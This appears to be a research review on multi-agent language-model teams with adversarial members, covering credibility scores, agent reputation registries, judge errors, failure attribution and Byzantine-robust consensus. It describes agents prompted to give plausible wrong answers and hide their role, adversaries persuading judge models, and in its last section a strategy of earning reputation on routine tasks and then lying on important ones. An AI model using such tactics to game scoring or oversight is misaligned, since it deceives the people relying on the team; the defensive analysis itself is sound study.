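The registry's summary function returns a plain average, and the contract puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to the range from 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain would need just one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, which is 259 times the cost of such a rating.

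The standard's designers anticipated part of this problem. A program that requests a summary must specify which reviewers to include, and the specification warns that averaging over everyone invites manipulation through fake identities. The program therefore needs a list of trusted reviewers, similar to EigenTrust's trusted peers. The designers expected separate services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

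The outside checks were missing too. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the third registry on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves that registry out because it held almost no data.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every feedback record refer to a verifiable interaction, or at least that summaries count records with and without evidence separately. The checked-rounds calculation supports separating them, because a little verified evidence loses its value when mixed with many unverified ratings. But using only the records with declared evidence would leave about 40 records for the 1,559 rated agents on Ethereum and about 860 for the 28,592 on Base. Proof of payment also shows only that money changed hands, so an adversary could pay for a service and then lie about it.

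*AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who bases payment decisions directly on such a score may put an unlimited amount at risk. It proposes limits based on how much trust honest agents extend to each part of the network. Adversaries can create and vouch for any number of identities within their own part, but this doesn't raise that part's limit.

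## What have experiments with mostly adversarial language-model teams shown?

The most direct evidence comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who tested credibility scores on teams in which three or four of the five agents were adversarial. The scores improved accuracy in nearly every setting. But they did not shift nearly all the weight to the honest agents, and some of the improvement probably has other causes.

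Each team ran on one small model: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). In the main experiments, two agents were instructed to solve the task, and the other three were instructed to give a wrong answer, make it seem plausible and hide their role. The sample prompt did not include an instruction to agree on a wrong answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose small models partly because stronger ones, such as GPT-4, resist adversarial teammates better.

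GPT-4o mini was the judge and received a reference solution where one existed. Most of the plotted runs cover 100 questions. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-MS (multiple-choice questions on high-school mathematics and statistics), HumanEval (programming problems), and a set of open-ended research questions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three communication patterns. In the standalone pattern, the agents exchange no messages, and the system picks the answer closest to the score-weighted centroid. In the random network, the system draws six links for each question from the ten possible pairs of agents, sometimes drawing the same pair twice. Linked agents see each other's answers and may revise their own. In the ordered chain, the system arranges the agents in descending order of credibility, and they exchange messages only with their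 neighbors. In the last two patterns, the coordinator model writes the team's answer.

### Accuracy with and without the scores

The table gives the accuracy of teams with two honest agents and three adversaries. The numbers in brackets are percentage-point differences from "naive coordination", in which the same coordinator does not see the scores.

| Model | Communication | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | Research questions |
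|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random network | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 40% (+7) | 52% (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordered chain | 43% (+20) | 44% (+16) | 32% (+15) | 84% (+20) |
| Mistral 7B | Random network | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 11.5% (+5.5) | 86% (+14) |
| Mistral 7B | Ordered chain | 13% (+11) | 32% (+6) | 8% (+6) | 77% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random network | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 65% (not given) | 59% (+17) |
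| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordered chain | 60% (+10) | 52% (+10) | 59.8% (+9) | 90% (+5) |

22 of the 23 differences favor the credibility scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and benchmark, but their table includes a loss of 7 points and a gain of 51. The gain of 51 is doubtful because it implies that the coordinator was right only 1% of the time without the scores. The same model reached 64% in the chain on the same kind of question, also without the scores, so something other than the adversaries probably lowered the coordinator's baseline.

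The table has no margins of error. If each figure came from 100 questions and the true accuracy was about 50%, two runs of the same system could easily differ by up to 14 points, so a single gain of 5 or 10 points is weak evidence that the scores help. The results for the random network are stronger evidence when taken together, because all 11 reported differences are positive. If the scores made no difference and the 11 comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 2,000 times.

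Compared with other ways of combining answers, the credibility scores did best on MMLU-MS but came second to majority voting on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to the difficulty of assigning contributions in mathematical reasoning, which they think sometimes gave adversaries too much credibility.

Majority voting could work with three adversaries out of five only because they did not always give the same wrong answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer, either because honest agents persuaded them or, they suggest, to avoid exposure after misleading others. Adversaries that make different mistakes also split their votes. The adversaries were in the majority, but they were a much weaker opponent than three agents voting as a block.

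Results from the standalone pattern support this. With Llama 3.2 agents and equal weights, the team gave fully correct answers to 54% of GSM8K questions despite its three adversaries. Credibility scores raised this to 57.6%, and they added 5.75 points on MATH and 2 points on MMLU-MS. This pattern tests the weights most directly, because the agents exchange no messages and no coordinating model adds its own reasoning. Its gains are much smaller than most of those in the table.

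Another test varied the number of adversaries on MMLU-MS from one to four. Accuracy with the scores stayed within about two points of 31%, while accuracy with the other methods fluctuated and never passed 24%. Ebrahimi and colleagues see this as evidence that the scores make a team less sensitive to the number of adversaries. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so even a team with four honest agents did only slightly better than chance, which left little accuracy for additional adversaries to reduce.

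### Did the scores converge?

Ebrahimi and colleagues caption their plots of credibility scores (CrS) "CrS convergence". The two main plots show a team of Qwen2.5 agents on GSM8K and a team of Llama 3.2 agents on the research questions, each over 100 questions. The marks on the score axes run from 0.25 to 0.60, which allows a rough estimate of the weight shares.

If both honest agents finished at 0.60 and all three adversaries at 0.25, the honest agents would hold 1.2 of the 1.95 points, or 62% of the weight, up from 40% at the start. If the curves ran past the last marks on the axis, almost to where the next ones would be, the honest share could reach 68%. These are upper limits, so the adversaries would still hold about a third of the weight or more. At best, the plots show the two groups' scores separating, without the honest agents gaining nearly all the weight. That would have required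 the adversaries' scores to be close to zero, far below the bottom of the axis.

In one of the rounds that Ebrahimi and colleagues print in full, the scores don't separate honest agents from adversarial ones. The two agents that appear to be honest had scores of 0.48 and 0.36 before the update. Together they held 38% of the weight, slightly less than they would have held under equal weighting. The highest score, 0.51, belonged to an agent that gave the same wrong answer throughout.

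Under the update rule, scores should move slowly. Suppose each adversary gets 0.1 more of the blame than each honest agent when the team fails, and 0.1 less of the credit when it succeeds. At Ebrahimi and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio of an honest score to an adversarial score then grows by about 0.01 per round. If all agents start with equal scores, two honest agents need about 41 rounds to outweigh three adversaries, and one honest agent needs about 139 to outweigh four. The assumed gap of 0.1 is consistent with the plots, where the ratio rises from 1 to 2.4 (0.60 divided by 0.25) over 100 rounds, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.09.

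Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their test with four adversaries for only 50 rounds. With a gap of 0.1, the honest agent would end with about 29% of the weight. If the team failed every time, even a judge that always divided all the blame equally among the four adversaries would need 55 rounds to give the honest agent more than half the weight. The honest agent could reach that point sooner if the team sometimes succeeded and the judge gave that agent most of the credit. Still, the better results in this test probably don't come from the honest agent outvoting the others.

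In plots for teams of one honest agent and one adversary, the scores seem to move less when a judge rates the agents' contributions than when the contributions are Shapley values. With communication and a judge, the axis runs from 0.55 to 0.85, so the honest agent's share can be at most about 61%. Without communication, the contributions are Shapley values and the axis runs from 0.2 to 1.0, which would allow a share of 83%.

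### What else could explain the gains?

If the adversaries vote as a block and the crossover takes 41 rounds, a weighted vote can gain accuracy only in the last 59 of 100 rounds. An average gain of 10.5 points over all 100 questions, like that of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, would then require a gain of about 18 points in those later rounds. But a coordinator that reads the scores might prefer the answer of the highest-scoring agent to the result of a weighted vote, even if that agent is only slightly ahead.

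The coordinator can also solve the problem itself. This could explain an advantage over majority voting, but not the differences in the table, because the coordinator has the same ability with and without the scores. Seeing numbers might still change how a small model processes the answers, regardless of their values. Giving the coordinator the same scores in shuffled order would test this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues report no such run.

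A small coordinator model may be easy to mislead. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent gave a factual answer, another forcefully defended a false one, and the same model judged between them. Across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, persuasive arguments could make the judge choose the false answer, often with high confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues state in their preprint that their system treats the coordinator as trusted.

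The order of the chain is another possible cause. In the test with four adversaries, the team with credibility scores used an ordered chain, while the methods compared with it used unordered ones. An honest agent at the head of the chain has one neighbor, compared with an average of 1.6 for an agent at a random position in a chain of five, so the ordering alone reduces the number of adversaries that can talk to the honest agent directly.

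The source of the order is also unclear. In their detailed description, Ebrahimi and colleagues sort the agents at the start of the experiment, when all new scores would be equal, so a meaningful order would need scores from earlier questions. If the chain test used such scores, the honest agent may have started with more than a fifth of the weight, and the crossover times above would be too long.

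### Harm before the answers are combined

Credibility scores affect the coordinator's decision but, in the random network, not who talks to whom. Adversaries can therefore mislead honest agents before the coordinator uses the scores. On a sample of 50 HumanEval problems, a single Llama 3.2 agent scored 32% before communication. After communication, a randomly chosen honest agent scored 16% in both the chain and the random network. The coordinator with credibility scores did no better, at 16% in the chain and 12% in the random network. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the coordinator's poor result to the judge's mistakes about code, but those mistakes can't explain why an honest agent's own answers got worse.

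The random network exposes honest agents to a lot of bad advice. In a team with two honest agents and three adversaries, six of the ten possible pairs connect an honest agent with an adversary, and only one connects the two honest agents. With six random links, a given honest agent hears from at least one adversary on 88% of questions, while the two honest agents exchange answers directly on only 47%.

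In the printed round where the two honest agents held 38% of the weight, the right answer was B, and three of the five agents apparently gave it before exchanging any messages. One honest agent began with B and later moved to A. The other began with D, changed to B, kept it through most of the discussion and then also moved to A. By the end nobody supported B, although an equally weighted vote at the start would have been right.

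On MMLU-MS, the reputation scores may have done little more than offset the harm from communication. Llama 3.2 teams reached 35% accuracy with equal weights and no messages. With messages and a coordinator but no reputation scores, accuracy fell to 20.5%, and adding the scores raised it to 35.5%. The random network with reputation scores did worse than equal-weight teams without communication on GSM8K (47.5% against 54%), but better on MATH (40% against 27%). These comparisons are rough because the teams without communication also combined their answers differently.

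Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one adversarial agent that argued coherently and confidently lowered a team's accuracy by 10 to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help, and neither did simple defensive prompts. The adversary could become more convincing when allowed to choose the best of several drafts or look up supporting documents, even poor-quality ones.

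Models can also mislead each other unintentionally. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counts how often one model's reasoning changed another's verdict. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times but revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three models. A stubborn, persuasive agent can thus strongly influence a team regardless of its accuracy. If the judge recognizes that influence, the agent's credibility should fall after failures, but by then it will have misled its teammates.

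Stronger models may be harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The same adversaries might therefore cause smaller losses in a team of current models than Ebrahimi and colleagues measured, but adversaries built on current models would also argue better.

### Methods that need no record of past tasks

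Some systems are designed to resist bad agents within a single task. They don't have to wait for reputation scores to build up, but they need another way to tell good answers from bad.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use each agent's confidence in its own answer to choose the team's answer. An agent first adopts the answer of any neighbor more confident than itself. The system then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their confidence as a number. In the other, a small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong estimates it from the model's internal activations.

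Zheng and colleagues report success with six "malicious" agents out of seven, and they also tested 14 out of 15. These are the highest shares of any experiment described here, but the agents weren't adversarial in the sense used so far. They were weaker models with the same prompts as the honest agent, and they reported their confidence sincerely. In the version with stated confidence, agents on average answered 59 to 70% of the GSM8K questions correctly before any exchange. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 52 to 65% of the time.

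In the version with the classifier, the six weaker agents were always wrong and the honest one was always right, yet the method found the right answer every time in every network tested. But each test used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. The classifier also requires access to the internals of every agent's model, so it can't be used on agents that someone else runs behind an interface. And because it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, its confidence estimates depend on an outside check made in advance.

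The version that uses stated confidence fails if an agent lies about its confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) took a team of four strong and two weaker honest agents and added one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. With GPT-5 as the strong model and every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17%. The adversary's answers spread through the team because agents copied their most confident neighbor.

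Lee and colleagues propose a method called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore the confidence of others and check the answers themselves. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbors.
2. It rates each answer it receives.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-rated answers, but only those rated below its own.
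4. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their ratings, and may keep its old answer.

*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbors that any reliable agent may have. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbors outside that group. Lee and colleagues show that discarding answers can't split such a network, and that every answer a reliable agent keeps is rated at least as high as the lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent. The kept answers may still be wrong, because the ratings come from the agent's own model.

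If all agents talk to each other, the connection requirement keeps *F* below half of the team. The method's guarantee therefore covers at most three unreliable agents in a team of seven, and never an adversarial majority. The tests stayed within this limit, with one to three adversaries among seven agents and one among nine. On 100 MATH problems, with GPT-4o mini as the strong model and one adversary, most of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 78 to 79% of problems. With the confidence-based method of Zheng and colleagues, they did so on 38 to 49%.

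In the tests of the most recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, four honest agents faced three adversaries on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The confidence-based method reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 100% to 10%, while Self-Anchored Consensus kept it at 93%. This shows that a strong model can filter out most bad answers by itself, but an equal vote before the agents communicated would have been right every time, because the honest agents outnumbered the adversaries. The adversaries were also fairly simple, since they repeated prepared answers from a weaker model and did not adapt their arguments.

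Six rounds of exchange among seven agents take 91 model calls per question, which is a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken agent may rate its neighbors' correct answers low and discard them.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has separate evaluator agents score the answers and combines their scores with a geometric median, a type of average that outliers can't move far. This method also relies on an honest majority, in this case among the evaluators.

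| Method | Bad agents in the tests | What they did | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores | 3 or 4 of 5 in the main tests | Gave plausible wrong answers on instruction | A good judge and a record of past tasks |
| Confidence-weighted consensus | 6 of 7 and 14 of 15 | Answered sincerely with weaker models | Honest or independently measured confidence |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 1 to 3 of 7, 1 of 9 | Repeated weak answers | Agents that can recognize good answers, and limits on bad neighbors |

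In the table, the experiments with the largest shares of bad agents used the mildest adversaries, so the methods can't be ranked by how many bad agents they tolerated. Only the credibility scores were tested on teams in which most agents were instructed to mislead.

### Stronger models and longer runs

No one appears to have published a repeat of the credibility-score experiments with stronger models or with runs much longer than 100 questions. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses reputation in teams of five, but its main performance comparisons involve identically configured agents, not a hostile majority. Zhang and colleagues cite credibility scoring as an example of weighting by past performance, but they don't include it among the seven methods they compare with MiniRep under attack.

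The published curves end too early to show whether the honest agents' share of the weight would keep growing in a longer run. If the gap in contributions stayed at 0.1, two honest agents would hold about 64% of the weight after 100 questions, 93% after 300 and 99% after 500. If the judge's errors or changes in the adversaries' behavior removed the gap, the shares would stop changing.

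## How good must the judge be?

The crossover times for graded answers assumed a judge that never errs. If a judge's errors don't depend on who wrote an answer, honest agents still gain most of the weight, but later. If the errors favor the adversaries, honest agents may never gain most of the weight.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge grades every agent's own answer but flips each verdict with probability *e*. An agent with a true average loss of *L* then has an average recorded loss of

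(1 − *e*)*L* + *e*(1 − *L*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*L*

The extra *e* is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The loss gap therefore shrinks from γ to (1 − 2*e*)γ, and the crossover time grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*). With two honest agents, three constant liars and η = 0.1, the crossover takes 5.4 rounds with a perfect judge, 10.8 rounds at *e* = 0.25 and 27 rounds at *e* = 0.4. At *e* = 0.5 the verdicts are random. Above that, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to earn a good grade, so the liars gain reputation relative to the honest agents.

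Judge errors delay a reliable ranking more than they delay the crossover. The Hoeffding bound on the probability of misranking depends on the square of the gap, so a 25% error rate, which halves the gap, quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach the same bound.

*Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) proves a regret bound for exponential weights when verdicts are flipped in this way. The extra loss over *T* rounds with *N* agents is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*) / (1 − 2*e*). The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, although that proof requires more than 65 million options. The system doesn't need to know *e*. The printed theorem for an unknown error rate uses a learning rate that depends on *e*, but its proof uses √(ln *N* / *T*), which doesn't depend on *e*.

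Many judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, or the reverse. The judge's effect then depends on Youden's index, *J*, which is the probability of accepting a right answer minus the probability of accepting a wrong one. If the judge treats all agents alike, the loss gap shrinks to *J*γ. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.35. It accepts most of the liars' answers, but the honest pair still takes over after about 15 rounds.

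In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same dividing line for a single language model trained on rewards from an unreliable checker. In their mathematical model, wrong solutions die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. Noise that leaves *J* positive mainly changes how fast they die out. They confirmed the boundary at zero by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python.

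*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural errors instead, using test suites that were too lenient but still separated right from wrong code on average. Wrong solutions did not become more common. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks. A checker with a good average *J* can therefore be nearly useless on some tasks, and an adversary whose wrong answers fall mostly on those tasks gets better grades than the average implies.

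### Errors that favor the adversary

A judge may also accept wrong answers more readily from some agents than from others. An adversary that argues well can persuade a language model judge, as happened in the debates in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. A judge that runs on the same model as an adversary may miss the same errors as that adversary. Rad and colleagues warn that AI grades can contain systematic biases as well as random noise.

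The following limit is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose an honest agent is right with probability *a*, and the judge errs on its answers with probability *e* in both directions. The agent then earns a good grade with probability

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

For *a* = 0.75 and *e* = 0.1, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. An adversary that is always wrong earns a good grade only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, which happens with probability *q*. Honest agents gain weight if *q* is below 0.70 and lose weight if it is above. The table gives average results for the team of two honest agents and three adversaries at η = 0.1.

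| Adversarial answers that the judge accepts | Loss gap in the recorded grades | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.8 rounds |
| 50% | 0.20 | 20 rounds |
| 60% | 0.10 | 41 rounds |
| 69% | 0.01 | 405 rounds |
| 70% | 0 | never |
| 80% | −0.10 | never; the honest share falls to 20% after 100 rounds |

The 70% limit depends on the honest agents being good at the task. If those agents are right only 30% of the time, the limit drops to 34%. Hard tasks therefore need a stricter judge, although they are usually also the hardest to grade. The limit also drops if the adversaries are sometimes right. If they are right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of their right answers, it can accept at most 40% of their wrong ones.

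More rounds do not correct this kind of bias. Over time, an agent's average grade approaches the rate at which the judge accepts its answers, whether or not that rate matches its accuracy. If the judge accepts 80% of a liar's answers and 70% of an honest agent's, the difference becomes clearer as random errors average out. After 1,000 rounds at those rates, the chance that the honest agent has the better record is below 1%. A lower learning rate would delay the honest agent's loss of weight but not prevent it.

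At exactly 70%, a liar's grades look the same as an honest agent's, so no rule that uses only the grades can tell them apart. Resler and Mansour prove a general result of this type for error rates that vary between options and rounds and that the learner can't see. A clearly better option can then produce the same feedback as a worse one, so any algorithm's extra loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

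It helps if the system knows how unreliable each verdict is. In Resler and Mansour's model, the learner can then ignore the noisiest verdicts. When error rates are spread evenly between zero and one half, its extra loss grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. A team could similarly leave the scores unchanged whenever the judge is guessing, provided that the judge's confidence is reliable. A designer can also measure *q* directly by giving the judge persuasive answers known to be wrong.

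### Grading the answer and assigning the blame

So far the judge has graded each agent separately. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, the judge grades the team's answer and then divides the credit or blame among the agents. Errors in grading the answer have different effects from errors in dividing the credit or blame.

Suppose the team is always wrong, so the correct reward is −1 in every round and only the contribution scores can separate the agents. If the judge wrongly accepts the team's answer with probability *f* and gives a reward of 1, the average reward becomes −(1 − 2*f*), and the honest agents gain at only (1 − 2*f*) times the normal speed. If the judge accepts more than half of the wrong answers, the scores move in the wrong direction. Accurate contribution scores then make this worse, because they give the undeserved rewards to the adversaries that shaped the answer.

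How accurate does the blame have to be? Assume that the judge correctly rejects the team's answer and assigns a share *s* of the blame to the adversaries as a group. With *m* adversaries and *h* honest agents, each adversary gets *s*/*m* and each honest agent gets (1 − *s*)/*h*. The adversaries' scores fall faster only if

*s* > *m* / (*m* + *h*)

The adversaries' share of the blame has to exceed their share of the team. The requirement gets stricter as their number grows, because more of them share that blame. The table gives average crossover times at η = 0.1 for a team that keeps failing.

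| Share of blame on the adversaries | 2 honest agents, 3 adversaries | 1 honest agent, 4 adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 rounds | 55 rounds |
| 90% | 16 rounds | 111 rounds |
| 80% | 24 rounds | never |
| 70% | 49 rounds | honest agent loses ground |
| 60% | never | honest agent loses ground |

With one honest agent among 99 adversaries, the judge would need to put more than 99% of the blame on the adversaries. When the judge graded each agent's own answer, the accuracy it needed did not depend on the number of adversaries.

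### Can language models find out who was at fault?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed runs from 127 teams of language models. Three experts identified the agent responsible for each of 184 failures and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on this and was unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations.

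Given the whole log, GPT-4o named the agent that caused the error in 51 to 55% of cases, compared with 12 to 29% for random guessing. Telling it the right answer to the task improved its accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Knowing that an answer is wrong, and even what the right one is, evidently helps little in identifying the agent responsible. Newer reasoning models of the time did not reliably do better. On one set of logs, DeepSeek R1 scored 57% and OpenAI's o1 scored 41%.

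Whether an accuracy of about 54% would be enough depends on which agents the judge blames when it is wrong. Suppose the most responsible agent in a team of five is one of three adversaries, and the judge puts all the blame on the agent it names. If its wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other four agents, half of them fall on the other two adversaries. The adversaries then receive about 77% of the blame, and the honest pair takes over in just under 30 rounds. If every wrong guess falls on an honest agent, the adversaries receive 54%, less than the required 60%, and the honest pair loses reputation relative to them.

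Zhang, Yin and colleagues found some support for the more favorable case. In the hand-built system they studied, all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though the methods made many errors on individual runs. But these agents made ordinary mistakes and did not try to shift the blame.

The definition of responsibility also works poorly for hostile teams. An agent counts as responsible if correcting its mistake would have turned failure into success, and if several agents qualify, only the one with the earliest mistake is blamed. Suppose two honest agents are right and three liars outvote them. Correcting any one liar would reverse the result, so all three qualify but only one is blamed. With one honest agent and four liars, correcting a single liar still leaves a wrong majority of three to two, so nobody qualifies. Shapley values avoid this problem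 because they are also calculated from smaller groups in which one liar changes the result.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several correct causes. Under this more forgiving standard and with repeated sampling, language models did well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best among those tested. This is encouraging for contribution scores, which can spread blame over several agents.

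Newer methods also try to separate an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The method first estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used those messages correctly. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the log did. Checks like these could keep an honest agent from being blamed for repeating an adversary's claim.

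To update reputation scores, the judge only has to identify which agent caused a failure, which is easier than finding the step where the error occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that all the methods it compared were much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

Even so, benchmark results may not predict how well a judge would update reputation scores. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on one benchmark, labelling every agent as faulty matched GPT-4.1 on a common accuracy measure, though it scored 19 points lower than GPT-4.1 when the measure required the exact set of faulty agents. In a reputation system, blaming everyone equally would leave the weight shares unchanged. On another benchmark, whose creators had inserted the errors, a simple classifier that read one step at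 a time found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from two of the systems. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs from one of these two. Inserted errors apparently leave traces in the text, and adversaries prompted to make mistakes might leave similar ones. Because the classifier succeeded by reading steps separately, a high score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a judge can follow an error from agent to agent.

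### What a weaker judge did to the credibility scores

To test a worse judge, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the team of Qwen2.5 agents it had to grade on GSM8K. They write that this "decreases this accuracy by 54%", from 75.5%. The team's accuracy would then be 21.5% if they mean percentage points, or about 35% if they mean a relative drop. Their usage elsewhere doesn't settle which they mean, because they write percentage-point gains with a percent sign but also call a fall from 12% to 6% a fall of 50%.

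On either reading, the team did far worse than the 65% it reached when the coordinator saw no scores at all. A reputation system with a bad judge can therefore be worse than none. Part of the drop may be measurement error. For teams without communication, Ebrahimi and colleagues count an answer as fully correct when the judge gives it a reward of 1. If they measured accuracy the same way here, the weaker judge may also have marked right answers as wrong.

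The scores became erratic with Llama 3.2 3B as judge. The marks on the plot's score axis run from 0 to 1 over only 50 questions, instead of from 0.25 to 0.60 over 100. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the large fluctuations to wrong assessments of the agents' contributions and to malformed output. In one example, the judge returned only two numbers, 0.2 and 0.8, for a team of five. If the software assigned them in order, the first two agents would have received the entire reward or penalty.

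The software can easily catch malformed lists by checking that there is one number per agent and that the numbers sum to 1. If either check fails, it can skip the update, which makes the scores change more slowly but doesn't push them in the wrong direction. A well-formed list would pass these checks even if the judge blamed the wrong agent.

The stronger judge, GPT-4o mini, also failed on HumanEval's programming problems, and at the simpler of its two jobs. It received the team's code, a reference solution and a set of test functions, yet it often gave incorrect code the full reward of 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how often. The coordinator was right on only 12 to 16% of the sampled problems, so nearly all rewards should have been negative. If GPT-4o mini exceeded the limit of accepting about half of the wrong answers, the scores would have favored the agents that contributed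 most to the faulty code.

The judge apparently read the tests instead of running them. Running them would have replaced its judgment with a result, at least for the cases the tests cover.

Longer discussions are harder to judge. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that attribution became less accurate as logs grew, and for the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, hardly any of the predicted steps were right. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, more links between agents lengthen the log until the software has to compress it to fit the judge's limit. They warn that repeated compression may remove information needed to assign credit.

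### Could the judge do the task alone?

A more capable judge would make fewer errors, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving it the task directly might work better than using it to supervise a team. They raise the same objection to an earlier system, in which a model stronger than the agents checks the final answer.

The experiments don't resolve the objection. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was stronger than the agents, but the comparison doesn't include GPT-4o mini solving the problems alone. Each round also takes two calls to the judge, one to grade the answer and one to assign credit, whereas solving the problem directly might take only one. A judge with a reference solution can grade problems it couldn't solve, but this requires the answer to be known already.

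Some tasks are easier to check than to solve. A computer can run tests on a program or verify a formal proof without being able to write either. In other tasks, the answer becomes known only later. In Arora and colleagues' stock market example, anyone can grade predictions once the prices are known, but that doesn't help them predict the next day's prices. In such tasks the team does something the judge cannot, and the scores use the late feedback to improve the weights for the next round.

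A weak judge can also identify the honest agents over many rounds if its errors are random. Suppose the tasks are yes/no questions and the judge, answering alone, would be right 60% of the time. Its verdicts on the example team are then wrong 40% of the time, but the honest agents still gain most of the weight after 27 rounds on average, and the team's accuracy then rises towards their 75%. This argument fails if the judge is biased towards the adversaries, so it applies least to judges that adversaries can persuade.

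Checking only some rounds addresses the objection on cost. Suppose one check costs as much as having the judge solve the task, and a round of teamwork costs a tenth of that. If the judge checks 10% of rounds, the whole system costs a fifth as much as using the judge for every task. If the scores stay unchanged in the other rounds, the honest pair needs the 54 rounds calculated earlier to take over. The saving reduces accuracy, because the team can't do much better than its best honest agent. If the judge would be right 95% of the time and is cheap enough to use on every task, it is better to replace the team with the judge.

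## How can agents that know the rule exploit it?

An agent that knows how scores are updated can answer well until it has enough weight and then start to lie. It can also register under several names, return under a new name after doing badly, or distort its reports to protect its score.

### Good behavior followed by betrayal

Under exponential weights, the ratio between two agents' scores changes only in rounds where their losses differ. An adversary therefore gains on an honest agent only when the adversary is right and the honest agent is wrong. It can't raise its relative score through easy tasks that every agent gets right.

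Suppose that for *K* rounds an adversary's average loss is lower than an honest agent's by δ. It then turns, and from that point its average loss is higher by γ. It starts the attack with a lead of *K*δ errors and gives up γ of that lead per round, so displacing it takes

extra rounds = *K* × δ / γ

on top of the usual crossover time. The learning rate cancels out. Say the three adversaries in the example team are right 90% of the time for 100 rounds, while the honest pair is right 75% of the time. Then δ is 0.15 and the lead is 15 errors. Once the adversaries lie in every round, γ is 0.75 and the lead lasts 20 rounds. At η = 0.1, the honest pair takes over after about 25 rounds of lying instead of 5.

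During the build-up, the team follows the adversaries' answers and makes about 10 errors, where an honest agent would make 25. In the 20 extra rounds of lying, the team makes 20 errors, where an honest agent would make 5. The 15 errors saved earlier offset the 15 added, in line with the regret bound. An adversary that is no more accurate than the honest agents during the build-up gains no lead over them.

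But this accounting treats all errors as equal, however much damage they do. An adversary can build its lead on routine questions and use it to lie on the 20 that matter most. A designer can counter this by scaling each loss to the value of the task. If a routine task is worth a thousandth of an important one, 100 routine rounds give a lead of only 0.015 errors, and the first lie on an important task wipes it out. The drawback is that routine tasks then reveal almost nothing about which agents are reliable.

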